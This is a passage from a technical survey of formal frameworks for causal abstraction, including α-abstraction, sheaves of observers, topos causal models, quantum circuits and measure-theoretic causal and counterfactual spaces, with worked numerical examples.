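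The inequality gives only an upper limit, and a simplified model can be more accurate than the detailed one. If reality behaves like version 1, where (0,1) and (1,0) both lead to C=1 half the time, then version 2 is wrong about both settings, while the chain derived from it is correct. The transformation error of 0.174 between version 2 and the chain then comes entirely from the inaccuracy of version 2, the detailed model.

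## Other categorical treatments: linked models, sheaves, toposes and quantum circuits

In the categorical definitions so far, a causal model is a functor that fills in a diagram with stochastic matrices. Other researchers have replaced the diagram, the matrices or both. This lets them handle models with unknown graphs, several observers who model the same system differently, and quantum circuits.

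### α-abstraction

Eigil Rischel's 2020 thesis introduced *α-abstraction*, which specifies separately how variables correspond and how their values correspond. D'Acunto, Zennaro and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle*, restate it as three pieces of data:

- a set R of *relevant* low-level variables;
- a surjective map a from R to the high-level variables;
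- for each high-level variable, a surjective function that computes its value from the relevant variables that a sends to it.

In the running example, all four low-level variables are relevant, a sends both B₁ and B₂ to B, and the functions together make up τ. Nothing here requires the two models to agree, so version 2 has the same α-abstraction as version 1. Agreement is a separate condition called *interventional consistency*. For any two disjoint sets S and T of high-level variables, it requires

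$$\alpha_T \circ P_L\big(a^{-1}(T) \mid \mathrm{do}(a^{-1}(S))\big) = P_H\big(T \mid \mathrm{do}(S)\big) \circ \alpha_S,$$

where α_S combines the functions for the variables in S. Version 2 fails this condition for S={B} and T={C}. The thesis also proposes an error for such cases, as *Causal Optimal Transport of Abstractions* (2023) notes, and FinMod likewise treats a map between models and its error as separate things.

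According to D'Acunto and colleagues, a constructive abstraction is a consistent α-abstraction in which every low-level variable is relevant and a map relates the noise terms of the two models. Beckers and Halpern do not require every low-level variable to be relevant, since they allow a leftover cluster. The noise requirement rules out the high-level model in which a single uniform number determines B given A, although that model is a consistent α-abstraction of version 1.

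Lorenz and Tull define constructive abstraction without mentioning noise. For finite CBNs in which every high-level variable is an output, their equations are equivalent to the one above. Their outputs also include the variables in S, but these match automatically because τ is a function. The query-based definition can therefore express everything that α-abstraction can in this setting.

But it is looser than the graph-based definitions. Zennaro points out that the map a need not respect arrows, whereas Otsuka and Saigo's homomorphism must. A modeller can also ignore variables. An example in *Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models* (2022) keeps only two low-level variables, S and C, and sends each to its own high-level counterpart.

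### Models as maps from noise to variables

D'Acunto and Battiloro (2025), in *The Relativity of Causal Knowledge*, represent an SCM as a functor that leaves out the graph. The source category has two objects and one arrow between them. The functor sends the first object to the probability space of the noise, the second to the probability space of the variables, and the arrow to the function that solves the equations.

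An abstraction is then a natural transformation with two components, one for noise and one for variables. Solving the low-level equations and then coarsening must give the same result as coarsening the noise and then solving the high-level equations. Interventional consistency extends this requirement to every high-level intervention. The resulting equations are nearly those of a uniform transformation, with the addition of α-abstraction's division into clusters.

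An intervention is also an arrow in this category. It leaves the noise unchanged and maps each state to the state that the same noise would have produced under the intervention. Take X₁ = Z₁ and X₂ = 2X₁ + Z₂, where Z₁ and Z₂ are noise. The state (1, 5) comes from the noise (1, 3), so do(X₁=3) maps it to (3, 9). X₂ would therefore have been 9 if X₁ had been 3. This is a counterfactual about one case, which the distributions under interventions don't determine.

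The construction works only if the state determines the noise, as it does in models with additive noise. It does not in the running example, where U₁ could be 0.5 or 0.9 when A=0 and B₁=0. Setting A to 1 changes B₁ to 1 if U₁ is 0.5 but not if it is 0.9, so no function of the state can represent do(A=1). D'Acunto and Battiloro mention a more general result for continuous variables, in which the agreement holds only for distributions and not for individual cases.

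Without a graph in the source category, the formalism cannot specify which low-level mechanisms implement a high-level one, but it applies even when neither the graph nor the equations are known. Lorenz and Tull note that this line of work uses a different kind of functor and a different notion of abstraction from theirs, and they leave the connection between the two to future work. The two approaches' equations coincide in the finite case, so most of the remaining work probably concerns the functors, specifically how to recover a solved model from a diagram of mechanisms and what to do when the diagram is unknown.

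### The semantic embedding principle

The *semantic embedding principle* concerns the way back from the high level to the low level. D'Acunto and colleagues require a map β from high-level to low-level states such that

$$\alpha \circ \beta = \mathrm{id}.$$

Embedding a high-level distribution in the low-level model and then abstracting it again must return the original distribution. The reverse need not hold, because abstraction loses detail. In the running example, β can send B=1 to (0,1), and adding the two bits gives 1 again. Every surjective function between finite sets has such a β, so both versions satisfy the principle. The principle is a condition on τ and can hold whether or not the models agree.

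The condition is stricter for linear maps. D'Acunto and colleagues write the abstraction as a matrix Vᵀ, take V as the embedding and require VᵀV = I. In a constructive abstraction, each row of Vᵀ uses only the variables of its own cluster, so different rows are orthogonal and the condition only requires each row to have length 1. For two real variables, the sum B₁+B₂ violates this requirement but (B₁+B₂)/√2 satisfies it, so the requirement only fixes the unit of measurement. V maps a high-level value s to (s/√2, s/√2), which puts the high-level distribution on a line in the low-level plane.

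For normal distributions, this gives a necessary condition that can be checked without interventions. If two low-level variables have a covariance matrix with eigenvalues 1 and 4, a single high-level variable must have a variance between 1 and 4. A pair of models that fails this test has no linear abstraction of the required form. Passing proves much less, and D'Acunto and colleagues acknowledge that even a map that matches the observed distributions perfectly may not be the true abstraction. Versions 1 and 2 illustrate this problem in the discrete case, because they can't be told apart by observing A, B and C.

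### Observers joined by a sheaf

All these definitions compare two models, one of which is an abstraction of the other. Observers of one system may have models that overlap only in part, like laboratories that measure different variables. A *network sheaf* describes this situation by assigning a set of possible data to each node and edge of a network, and a map from each node's set to the set of each edge that touches it. A *global section* is a choice of data for every node such that the maps from the two ends of each edge give the same result.

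D'Acunto and Battiloro give an example with three observers in a row, with three, five and three variables respectively. Observers 1 and 2 share a coarse variable X, which observer 1 computes from two variables and observer 2 from the first three of their five. Observers 2 and 3 share a coarse variable Y, which observer 2 computes from the last three variables and observer 3 from two. The maps are linear and each observer has a normal distribution with mean 0, so only the variances of X and Y matter. If the distributions of observers 1 and 2 both give X a variance of 4, and those of observers 2 and 3 both give Y a variance of 9, the three distributions form a global section. If observer 3's distribution instead gives Y a variance of 7, they do not, because the distributions disagree on the edge between observers 2 and 3.

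A *cosheaf* supplies maps in the opposite direction, from edges to nodes. One can use the sheaf and cosheaf together to work out how observer 1's distribution looks to observer 3, by reducing it to X, embedding X in observer 2's variables, reducing these to Y, and embedding Y in observer 3's variables. D'Acunto and Battiloro call the result *relative causal knowledge*, and it depends on the path. In this example, only observer 2's third variable contributes to both X and Y, so everything observer 3 learns about observer 1 passes through it.

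The data at a node are all the probability distributions over its variables, so versions 1 and 2 of the running example would have identical sets of data, although their effects differ. The causal content comes entirely from requiring the maps to the edges to be interventionally consistent.

D'Acunto and Battiloro justify using whole spaces of distributions with a theorem that any mixture of a model's observational and interventional distributions results from a *soft* intervention, which replaces mechanisms without changing their parents. This cannot hold in general. For example, if X₁ and X₂ are independent, an equal mixture of do(X₁=0, X₂=0) and do(X₁=1, X₂=1) makes them perfectly correlated, but a soft intervention would leave them independent because their new mechanisms would have no parents and independent noise. The sheaf construction is still valid, because applying a function to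 a mixture always gives the mixture of the results.

D'Acunto, Di Lorenzo and Barbarossa (2025), in *Networks of Causal Abstractions*, avoid the problem by letting each node hold a *mixture causal model*, in which hidden variables select one of several sets of mechanisms. They also change what the observers must agree on. Each edge now joins a detailed model to an abstraction of it and carries the detailed model's variables. A global section requires the detailed distribution to equal the embedded coarse one.

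This is a much stronger demand, as their numerical example shows. Model 1 has three variables, and models 2 and 3 are two different abstractions of it with two variables each:

$$V_{12}^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0.83 & 0 & 0.56 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad V_{13}^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.29 & 0.96 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The embedding of model 2 gives states of the form (0.83s, r, 0.56s), and the embedding of model 3 gives states of the form (p, 0.29q, 0.96q). Each form describes a plane, and model 1's distribution must lie in both. The planes meet in the line spanned by (0.83, 0.17, 0.56), so a global section leaves all three models with only one dimension of variation.

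D'Acunto and colleagues prove that every edge of a connected network satisfies the semantic embedding principle exactly when embedding and then abstracting always returns the coarse model's distribution. They relate the existence of a global section to the dimension of the space of settings on which all the maps agree. That dimension is 1 here. A distribution that puts all its probability on zero is always a trivial solution. The dimension reaches its maximum, the number of variables in the coarsest model, exactly when a directed path of embeddings leads from that model to every other. They also prove that if a global section exists and each observer repeatedly mixes their own distribution with their neighbours', always keeping some weight on their own, the network converges to a global section.

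Convergence is not always desirable, however. In the example, the initial distributions of models 2 and 3 are exact abstractions of model 1's, so nothing needs correcting by the ordinary standard. After 100 rounds of mixing, all three distributions have collapsed onto a line. The observers now agree, but model 1 has lost two of its three dimensions. D'Acunto and Battiloro's weaker condition, agreement on shared coarse variables, is more useful for checking whether existing models are compatible.

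### Topos causal models

Mahadevan (2025), in *Topos Causal Models*, asks for a category in which causal models behave like sets. A *topos* is a category with several of the properties that make sets convenient to work with:

- *Limits and colimits* combine objects according to a diagram. For two functions f and g with the same target, one limit is the set of pairs (x, y) with f(x) = g(y).
- A *subobject classifier* generalises the yes-or-no function that says whether an element belongs to a subset.
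- *Exponential objects* collect all the maps from one object to another.
- An *internal logic* allows statements about the objects, possibly with more truth values than true and false.

An object in Mahadevan's category consists of noise variables, other variables, and the functions that determine those other variables from the noise. By the main theorems, this category has all limits and colimits and is a topos. Limits could be useful for abstraction because they provide a way to merge models. If two detailed models map to the same coarse model, their limit over that model contains exactly the pairs of detailed states that map to the same coarse state. The definitions based on queries and mechanisms have no such merging operation, and they lack the internal logic of a topos.

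Mahadevan also claims that limits and colimits "solve" any causal diagram by approximating it with a single global function. But a limit can exist without being close to any model of interest, so its existence does not bound the approximation error.

The claim that interventions are subobjects is harder to accept. The definition describes the arrows between models only as "ways of transitioning" from one to another. A natural reading is that an arrow is a pair of maps, one on noise and one on variables, that commutes with the functions of the two models. The category is then a topos, by a standard result, but an intervention need not be a subobject. For example, in a model with a single coin, A = U_A, the two contexts give A different values. After do(A=1), A equals 1 whichever way the coin lands, so no pair of injective maps can embed the intervened model in the original. Under this reading,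 a subobject is a restriction to some of the contexts, which is closer to conditioning than to intervening.

Mahadevan's arrows relate a model to its submodels or to equivalent models, and none of these theorems concerns abstraction between levels. Under the reading above, a pair of surjective maps would be a candidate for an abstraction, much as in D'Acunto and Battiloro's category, but one would also have to require agreement under matching interventions, as they do.

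### Quantum circuits with a classical explanation

Lorenz and Tull apply their definition of abstraction, unchanged, to models that take their values in a different category, QC. Classical wires in QC carry values from a finite set, and quantum wires carry the states of systems such as qubits. Its processes include stochastic matrices, quantum gates, *encoders* that turn classical inputs into quantum states, and measurements. A quantum circuit can therefore be the low-level model in an abstraction whose high-level model is a classical causal model. The map τ from a set of qubits to a classical variable is then a measurement.

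A classical causal model gives each child of a variable its own copy of the value, but an unknown quantum state cannot be copied. Lorenz and Tull therefore give each variable a second box, which distributes the output of the variable's mechanism among its children. This box copies the value in a classical model, but in a quantum circuit it can pass different output wires of a gate to different later gates.

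They then adapt two kinds of query. An *opening* query removes the box that produces a variable and lets any state enter in its place, as the abstract do-intervention does in a classical model. An *interchange* query runs the circuit on a second input up to the chosen variable and inserts the resulting state into the run on the first input.

Suppose someone wants to interpret the output of a gate U as a classical variable X in a high-level model. The weakest condition is that the circuit and the model give the same outputs for the same inputs, which doesn't constrain X. Interchange also requires that replacing U's output with its output on another input has the same effect as setting X to its value for that other input. Opening requires that, for *every* quantum state at that point, the rest of the circuit behaves as if someone had measured the state with τ and passed on only the result.

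A single qubit shows how much stronger the opening condition is than interchange. The usual measurement distinguishes the states 0 and 1, but gives a random bit for each of the superpositions + and −. A Hadamard gate turns + into 0 and − into 1. Suppose another input controls whether the circuit applies a Hadamard gate to the qubit before the final measurement. To predict the output in both cases, X would have to record exactly both whether the state is 0 or 1 and whether it is + or −, which no measurement can do. The opening condition therefore fails for every τ. Interchange can still succeed if U only produces the states 0 and 1, because it then never tests + or −.

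Lorenz and Tull consider interchange the more practical test because it needs only classical inputs. But a second input can supply several variables at once only if no directed path connects them. In their example, a circuit guesses where a photograph was taken, and the road type in the picture helps determine the country. One run cannot supply both variables, because the circuit uses up the road-type state in producing the country state. Lorenz and Tull also worry that training a circuit to satisfy such conditions could remove the quantum coherence that was the reason for using it.

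The definitions for classical causal models cannot describe these circuits, but most of the circuits are also not causal models in the full sense. General quantum causal models use higher-order maps, which take whole processes as inputs, and Lorenz and Tull leave abstraction from those models to future work.

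## Causal spaces: causality built on probability spaces

A causal model can also specify the effects of interventions directly, without describing the mechanisms that produce each variable. Park, Schölkopf and colleagues (2023) do this in *A Measure-Theoretic Axiomatisation of Causality* by adding one kind of object to an ordinary probability space. They argue that axioms for causality should start from the widely accepted axioms of probability that Kolmogorov published in 1933.

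### Outcomes, events and kernels

A probability space consists of a set Ω of outcomes, a collection H of events and a measure P that gives every event a probability. H must be a *σ-algebra*, meaning that it contains Ω, the complement of each of its events, and the union of any sequence of them. In a causal space, Ω is also a product of sets Ω_t, one for each index t in a set T, and H is the smallest σ-algebra containing all events about single components. For any subset S of T, H_S contains the events that depend only on the components indexed by S.

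Interventions require these separate components. If someone loads a die so that it always shows six, the probability of a one falls to zero, but only because the probabilities must add up to 1. This is not a causal effect, because a causal effect has to run from one component to another.

A *causal space* is a quadruple (Ω, H, P, K), where K contains a *causal kernel* K_S for every subset S of T. The number K_S(ω, E) is the probability of the event E when someone sets the variables in S to the values they have in ω. It doesn't depend on the rest of ω. There are two axioms:

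$$K_\emptyset(\omega, E) = P(E),$$

$$K_S(\omega, D \cap E) = 1_D(\omega)\, K_S(\omega, E) \ \text{ for every } D \text{ in } H_S,$$

where 1_D(ω) is 1 if ω belongs to D and 0 otherwise. By the first axiom, intervening on nothing changes nothing. By the second, the variables that someone sets do take the chosen values.

In the running example, Ω has 16 outcomes and H contains all 65,536 sets of outcomes. T is {A, B₁, B₂, C}, which has 16 subsets, so there are 16 kernels. The table gives three of them for version 2, since the kernel for the empty set is P itself.

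| (A, B₁, B₂) | P = K_∅, C=0 | P = K_∅, C=1 | K_{A}, C=0 | K_{A}, C=1 | K_{B₁,B₂}, C=0 | K_{B₁,B₂}, C=1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | 0.288 | 0.032 | 0.576 | 0.064 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| (0,0,1) | 0.056 | 0.024 | 0.112 | 0.048 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| (0,1,0) | 0.024 | 0.056 | 0.048 | 0.112 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| (0,1,1) | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.004 | 0.036 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| (1,0,0) | 0.0405 | 0.0045 | 0.081 | 0.009 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
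| (1,0,1) | 0.0735 | 0.0315 | 0.147 | 0.063 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| (1,1,0) | 0.0315 | 0.0735 | 0.063 | 0.147 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| (1,1,1) | 0.0245 | 0.2205 | 0.049 | 0.441 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The columns for K_{A} give the probability of each outcome when someone sets A to the value it has in that outcome. If someone sets A to the other value, the outcome has probability 0 by the second axiom. The columns for the pair work the same way. A remains a fair coin when someone sets the pair.

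The same definition applies to continuous variables. Park and colleagues take the altitude and temperature of a random place, with means of 1,000 metres and 10 degrees, variances of 300 and 1, and a covariance of −15. The kernel for altitude is the ordinary conditional distribution, so fixing the altitude at e metres gives a temperature with mean (1200−e)/20 and variance ¼. The kernel for temperature leaves the distribution of altitude unchanged, so heating the place to 11 degrees keeps the expected altitude at 1,000 metres, whereas observing 11 degrees would lower it to 985.

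### Interventions

An intervention on a set U of variables puts a probability measure Q on the events in H_U. The new measure on all events is

$$P^{\mathrm{do}(U,Q)}(E) = \int Q(d\omega)\, K_U(\omega, E).$$

A do-intervention is the case where Q assigns all its probability to one setting. The coin toss between (0,1) and (1,0) is also a single intervention here, with Q assigning probability ½ to each.

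The result has to be a causal space too, with kernels for whatever anyone does next, and Q alone doesn't determine these. Suppose that after the coin toss someone sets B₁ to 1. If B₂ keeps its value from the toss, it is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and P(C=1) is 0.8. If a device always gives B₂ the opposite value to B₁, P(C=1) is 0.7. Park and colleagues therefore let an intervention include a family L of causal kernels on U, and define

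$$K_S^{\mathrm{do}(U,Q,L)}(\omega, E) = \int K_{S\cup U}\big((r, u),\, E\big)\; L_{S\cap U}(\omega, du),$$

where u runs over the settings of U, and r contains the values in ω of the variables that are in S but not in U. First L determines the values in U, and then the original kernel for S∪U determines everything else. In a *hard* intervention, the variables in U do not affect one another, as in the case that gave 0.8. If S includes all of U, the second intervention overwrites the first. Park and colleagues prove that the new kernels always satisfy both axioms.

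### From structural causal models to causal spaces

Every acyclic SCM yields exactly one causal space, in which the kernel K_S(ω, E) is the probability of E under the do-intervention that sets the variables in S to their values in ω. Park and Zhou (2025) note in *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* that a causal space takes these kernels as basic. It therefore contains no noise terms, and several SCMs can yield the same causal space.

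Park and colleagues think that kernels also match what experimenters do, which is to change a few variables and watch what happens to the whole system. A structural equation instead describes how all the other variables affect a single one.

Their examples include three situations that acyclic SCMs handle badly or not at all. In the first, monthly ice-cream sales and shark attacks in the United States are correlated, although neither causes the other. In an SCM with only these two variables, independent noise terms and no arrow, the variables would be independent. The modeller therefore has to add temperature as a common cause, then perhaps the state of the economy, and stopping anywhere assumes that nothing else is missing. In a causal space with just the two variables, P contains the correlation, and setting either variable leaves the distribution of the other unchanged. This advantage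 disappears if the definition of an SCM allows correlated noise terms, because two variables and no arrow are then enough.

The second situation is a cycle, in which each variable affects the other. For example, if a government holds the supply of rice at 3 million tonnes, the price per kilogram settles around 4,500 won, with a standard deviation of 500. If it fixes the price at 6,000 won instead, farmers grow more, and the supply settles around 4 million tonnes. Structural equations for a cycle may have no solution, as with X=Y and Y=X+1, or many, as with X=Y and Y=X. A causal space specifies P and the two kernels directly, so it doesn't require solving equations.

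Continuous time is the strongest case. Brownian motion is a random path that starts at 0 and whose value at time t has variance t. Setting the path to 0 at time 1 makes it jump to 0 and start afresh, but leaves the past unchanged, so the variance at time ½ is still ½. Observing that the path is at 0 at time 1 is instead evidence about its earlier values, and the variance at time ½ falls to ¼. No SCM can express this, even with correlated noise, because a moment in continuous time has no parents. Between it and any earlier moment lies another that screens off the earlier one.

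### Active and dormant effects

Without arrows, causal spaces need another definition of what affects what. Park and colleagues distinguish three cases for a set U of variables and an event E:

- U has *no causal effect* on E if K_S(ω, E) = K_{S∖U}(ω, E) for every S and ω, so that dropping U from any intervention makes no difference.
- U has an *active* effect if K_U(ω, E) ≠ P(E) for some ω, so that setting U alone can change the probability of E.
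- Otherwise U has a *dormant* effect, which appears only in combination with other interventions.

Park, Yang and Icard (2026), in *Counterfactual spaces*, give an example with three bits whose eight combinations are equally likely. Setting only the first bit leaves the third equally likely to be 0 or 1. Setting only the second to 0 makes the third 0 with probability ¼, and setting the first two both to 0 reduces that probability to ⅛. The first bit therefore has a dormant effect on the third. If a modeller leaves out the second bit, the model no longer contains this effect, whereas an active effect remains as long as the model includes both its variables. A coarser model can thus correctly show no effect of U on E among its own variables, even though U has one in the detailed model.

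### What the axioms leave open

The axioms constrain each kernel separately, so a modeller can choose the kernel for each subset without regard to the others, except for K_∅, which must equal P. For four binary variables, the 16 kernels have 175 free parameters, while the CBN of the running example has 9. For ten binary variables, a causal space has 989,527 free parameters and a CBN has at most 1,023.

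This freedom costs inferences. Suppose someone knows P in version 2 exactly and wants to predict C under do(B₁=0, B₂=1) without carrying it out. What they can conclude depends on what else they assume:

| Assumption | P(C=1) under do(B₁=0, B₂=1) |
|---|---|
| The graph of the running example, without hidden causes | 0.3 |
| Some SCM with unique solutions, perhaps with hidden causes | between 0.06 and 0.87 |
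| The axioms of a causal space | between 0 and 1 |

The middle row holds because, in an SCM, setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing. The pair is (0,1) and C is 1 with probability 0.0555 when nobody intervenes, and in those contexts C is still 1 after the intervention. Likewise, C remains 0 with probability at least 0.1295. In general, every SCM with unique solutions satisfies

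$$P(R{=}r,\, Y{=}y \mid \mathrm{do}(S{=}s)) \;\le\; P(Y{=}y \mid \mathrm{do}(S{=}s,\, R{=}r)).$$

The three-bit example violates this inequality. In the example, setting the first bit to 0 makes the other two both 0 with probability ¼. By the inequality, setting the first two bits to 0 should make the third 0 with probability at least ¼, but in the example this probability is ⅛. So no SCM with unique solutions can produce the example, whatever hidden causes one adds.

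Real data could violate the inequality if setting a variable did more than fix its value, as when a drug lowers cholesterol and also damages the liver. A causal space can represent such results without an extra variable for the side effect, so the modeller may not notice from the causal space that the intervention did more than fix the variable's value.

Park and colleagues discuss the loss in terms of three properties that Galles and Pearl proposed as axioms for SCMs. *Effectiveness*, which requires intervened variables to have the distribution assigned to them, follows from the second axiom of causal spaces. *Reversibility* fails, for example in a causal space with two switches that are always in opposite positions when left alone, but where setting either switch makes the other move to match it. No structural equations describe these switches, because equations that made each switch copy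 the other would also hold when nobody touched them.

*Composition*, the principle behind the inequality, also fails in causal spaces, but Park and colleagues' restatement of it for distributions is so strong that ordinary SCMs violate it. Under their version, replacing a variable's natural values with random ones from the same distribution must make no difference. If a hidden cause makes X₂ and X₃ always equal, and Y=1 when they are equal, then replacing X₂ with a fresh coin toss changes Y. The inequality better shows what causal spaces lose relative to SCMs, because SCMs with hidden causes satisfy it.

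Changes to single mechanisms also become harder to describe. Park and colleagues remark that suitable choices of Q and L produce any soft intervention, but they prove that after an intervention on U, variables outside U no longer affect those inside. To change how C responds to B₁ and B₂ while A still influences B₁ and B₂, the modeller must therefore include all four variables in U and write out the whole new causal space, whereas in a CBN the modeller would replace one matrix.

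### How the authors answer

Park and colleagues consider the separation of P from the kernels an advantage, and add assumptions that link them when needed. They call U a *source* of an event E if K_U(ω, E) is the conditional probability of E given the variables in U, so that E has the same probability whether U is set to a value or observed to have it. Altitude is a source of temperature, but temperature is not a source of altitude. After any intervention on U, U is a source of every event, which is why a randomised trial can measure effects by comparing groups.

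They also prove conditions under which P determines the effect of an intervention. To find the effect of do(B₁=1) on C in the running example, one needs two facts. Setting B₁ must not affect A, and C must have the same distribution given A and B₁ after the intervention as before. Then, in version 2,

$$P(C{=}1 \mid \mathrm{do}(B_1{=}1)) = \tfrac12 \cdot 0.74 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0.84 = 0.79,$$

where 0.74 and 0.84 are the observed frequencies of C=1 among cases with B₁=1 and A=0 or A=1. Anyone who has the graph can read both facts off it. In a causal space, each is a separate assumption.

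*Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* provides one kind of modularity by defining the product of two causal spaces. The product's kernels are the products of its parts' kernels, and the parts have no effect on each other. Because it only joins systems that do not interact, it can't build the chain A→B→C from a part for A→B and a part for B→C, as composition of string diagrams can. The paper also calls two events *causally independent* on U if they are independent whenever someone sets U. In the running example, B₁ and B₂ are causally independent on {A, C}, although observing A and C makes them dependent.

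Park and colleagues concede that causal spaces cannot compete with existing frameworks in interpretability, and that those frameworks better capture the assumptions needed to infer effects from observational data. They compare their axioms to measure theory, which is valuable even though applied statisticians rarely use it. Park, Yang and Icard add that an SCM specifies a space compactly, just as a mean and a variance specify a normal distribution. This is a good defence of the axioms as a foundation, but inference still relies mostly on the graph. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) even adds a directed acyclic graph to the definition, alongside the kernels.

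### Counterfactual spaces

A causal space gives the distribution of C after do(A=1), but not the probability that C would have been 1 under do(A=1) when A and C were in fact both 0. SCMs answer such questions by applying the altered equations to the actual case's noise terms, which a causal space lacks. Park and colleagues sketched an extension in 2023 with kernels that take an observation and an intervention as inputs. Park, Yang and Icard take a simpler approach and represent a factual and a counterfactual world in a single space.

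A *counterfactual probability space* is a probability space whose outcomes are pairs, with one part for each world. It needs no new axiom. A *counterfactual causal space* also has causal kernels, and it adds one axiom to the previous two. If T_F contains the indices of the factual world, every factual event E must satisfy

$$K_S(\omega, E) = K_{S \cap T_F}(\omega, E),$$

and the same must hold with the worlds exchanged. Intervening in one world therefore cannot change the probability of anything that concerns only the other. It can change how the two worlds go together.

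Their main example is a student who may attend a revision class and then passes or fails an exam. In 17% of cases, the student skips the class and fails in the factual world. The table divides this 17% according to what happens in the counterfactual world:

| Counterfactual world | Attends, passes | Attends, fails | Skips, passes | Skips, fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
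| Someone forces the student to attend | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |
| Someone keeps the student away | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.14 |

Each row adds up to 0.17, as the new axiom requires. If nobody intervenes, the student passes in the counterfactual world with probability 0.03/0.17 = 18%. Among the cases where the student happens to attend in that world, the probability is 0.01/0.05 = 20%. If someone forces the student to attend, the probability is 0.04/0.17 = 24%.

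In a standard SCM, both worlds share every noise term, so the worlds are identical unless there is an intervention. Here, a student who attends in one world has only an 81% probability of attending in the other. The worlds can share everything, nothing, or anything in between. *Backtracking* SCMs, which give each world its own noise terms and let them be correlated across worlds, already allow this, but only without interventions. Park, Yang and Icard show how to turn SCMs, backtracking SCMs and models of potential outcomes into counterfactual spaces. They conclude that counterfactuals do not presuppose interventions, contrary to Pearl's "ladder of causation", which puts counterfactuals on the rung above interventions.

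Counterfactual spaces also capture a distinction that mattered for abstraction. The high-level chain A→B→C can have one noise term for B or keep both U₁ and U₂. Both versions yield the same causal space, but only the one with two noise terms made the abstraction uniform. If A is set to 0 in one world and to 1 in the other, B equals 1 in both worlds with probability 0.12 when there are two noise terms, but never when there is only one. The two versions therefore yield different counterfactual causal spaces.

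The statistician Philip Dawid has argued that a theory of such quantities is pointless, because no data can confirm them. Nobody can set A to both values in the same case, so no experiment on the chain can distinguish 0.12 from 0. Park, Yang and Icard accept that validating counterfactuals requires assumptions, but consider them too central to human thought to leave without axioms. Dawid's objection is weaker when the system is a computer program, because one can rerun it with the same random numbers.

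## Maps between causal spaces

In probability theory, a Markov kernel from one probability space to another can carry the first distribution to the second. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (Buchholz, Park and Schölkopf) extends this idea to causal spaces, where the map must also carry the causal kernels. The definition covers both simplifying a system and placing it inside a larger one.

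### Two maps and two conditions

Let one causal space have outcomes Ω¹, index set T¹, measure P¹ and causal kernels K¹, and let another have Ω², T², P² and K². A map from the first to the second has two parts:

- a Markov kernel κ from Ω¹ to Ω², which gives each outcome of the first space a distribution over outcomes of the second;
- a function ρ from T¹ to T², which assigns each variable of the first space to a variable of the second.

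For a set S of variables in the second space, ρ⁻¹(S) contains the variables that ρ sends into S. The pair (κ, ρ) is *admissible* if, for every S in the image of ρ and every event E about S alone, κ(ω, E) depends only on the values in ω of the variables in ρ⁻¹(S). In measure-theoretic terms, κ(·, E) is measurable with respect to H¹ restricted to ρ⁻¹(S). In the running example, the value of B may depend on B₁ and B₂ but not on A or C. Admissibility rules out τ′, the map from the first section that flipped C when A=0 and B=1, because the value it gives C depends on A and B.

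An admissible pair is a *causal transformation* if it meets two conditions. *Distributional consistency* requires κ to carry P¹ to P²:

$$\int P^1(d\omega)\, \kappa(\omega, E) = P^2(E) \ \text{ for every event } E.$$

*Interventional consistency* requires

$$\int K^1_{\rho^{-1}(S)}(\omega, d\omega')\, \kappa(\omega', E) = \int \kappa(\omega, d\omega')\, K^2_S(\omega', E)$$

for every outcome ω, every S in the image of ρ and every event E about variables in that image. The left side intervenes in the first space and then translates the result. The right side translates ω and then intervenes in the second space. Written as compositions of kernels, the conditions are

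$$\kappa \circ P^1 = P^2, \qquad \kappa \circ K^1_{\rho^{-1}(S)} = K^2_S \circ \kappa.$$

If κ is an ordinary function f, the second condition becomes

$$K^1_{\rho^{-1}(S)}(\omega, f^{-1}(E)) = K^2_S(f(\omega), E).$$

Because ρ determines which variables to set and κ determines the corresponding values, the modeller does not choose a list of allowed interventions or a separate intervention map.

### An example with real-valued variables

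Buchholz and colleagues illustrate the definition with two SCMs. The low-level model is

$$X_1 = N_1, \quad X_2 = N_2, \quad Y_1 = 3X_1 + X_2 + U_1, \quad Y_2 = X_2 + U_2,$$

with independent standard normal noise. The high-level model is X = N and Y = 3X + U, where N and U are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variances 2 and 5. The function f sends (x₁, x₂, y₁, y₂) to (x₁+x₂, y₁+2y₂), and ρ assigns X₁ and X₂ to X, and Y₁ and Y₂ to Y.

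Distributional consistency holds because both models give X and Y a joint normal distribution with mean 0, variances 2 and 23, and covariance 6. Interventional consistency also holds. When X₁ and X₂ are set to x₁ and x₂, Y₁+2Y₂ has mean (3x₁+x₂) + 2x₂ = 3(x₁+x₂) and variance 1+4 = 5, the same as Y in the high-level model under do(X=x₁+x₂). Setting Y₁ and Y₂ leaves X₁ and X₂ unchanged, and setting Y leaves X unchanged.

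This example works for any noise distribution, although the paper calls it crucial here that all the distributions are normal. The equations imply Y₁+2Y₂ = 3(X₁+X₂) + (U₁+2U₂), so a high-level model with N = N₁+N₂ and U = U₁+2U₂ always satisfies both conditions. The weight 2 is essential because it gives X₁ and X₂ equal effects on the high-level Y. If f used Y₁+Y₂, the settings (1,0) and (0,1) would both have X=1 but would give Y means of 3 and 2. A high-level model with Y = 2.5X + U and a noise variance of 2.5 would still match the observed distribution, so the problem would show up only under interventions.

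### The running example

For the running example, ρ sends B₁ and B₂ to B and leaves A and C alone. The part of κ that concerns B is the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

with columns for the settings (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) and rows for B = 0, 1 and 2. The full kernel also copies A and C, so it has 16 columns and 12 rows.

Distributional consistency holds in both versions, because each gives A, B and C the same joint distribution as the chain. Interventional consistency has one equation for each of the eight sets S of high-level variables. If S contains C, the equation involves no mechanism for C, so it holds in both versions. It also holds in both if S is empty or {A}, since these interventions have the same effect in both versions. The equations for the remaining sets, {B} and {A,B}, compare individual settings of the pair.

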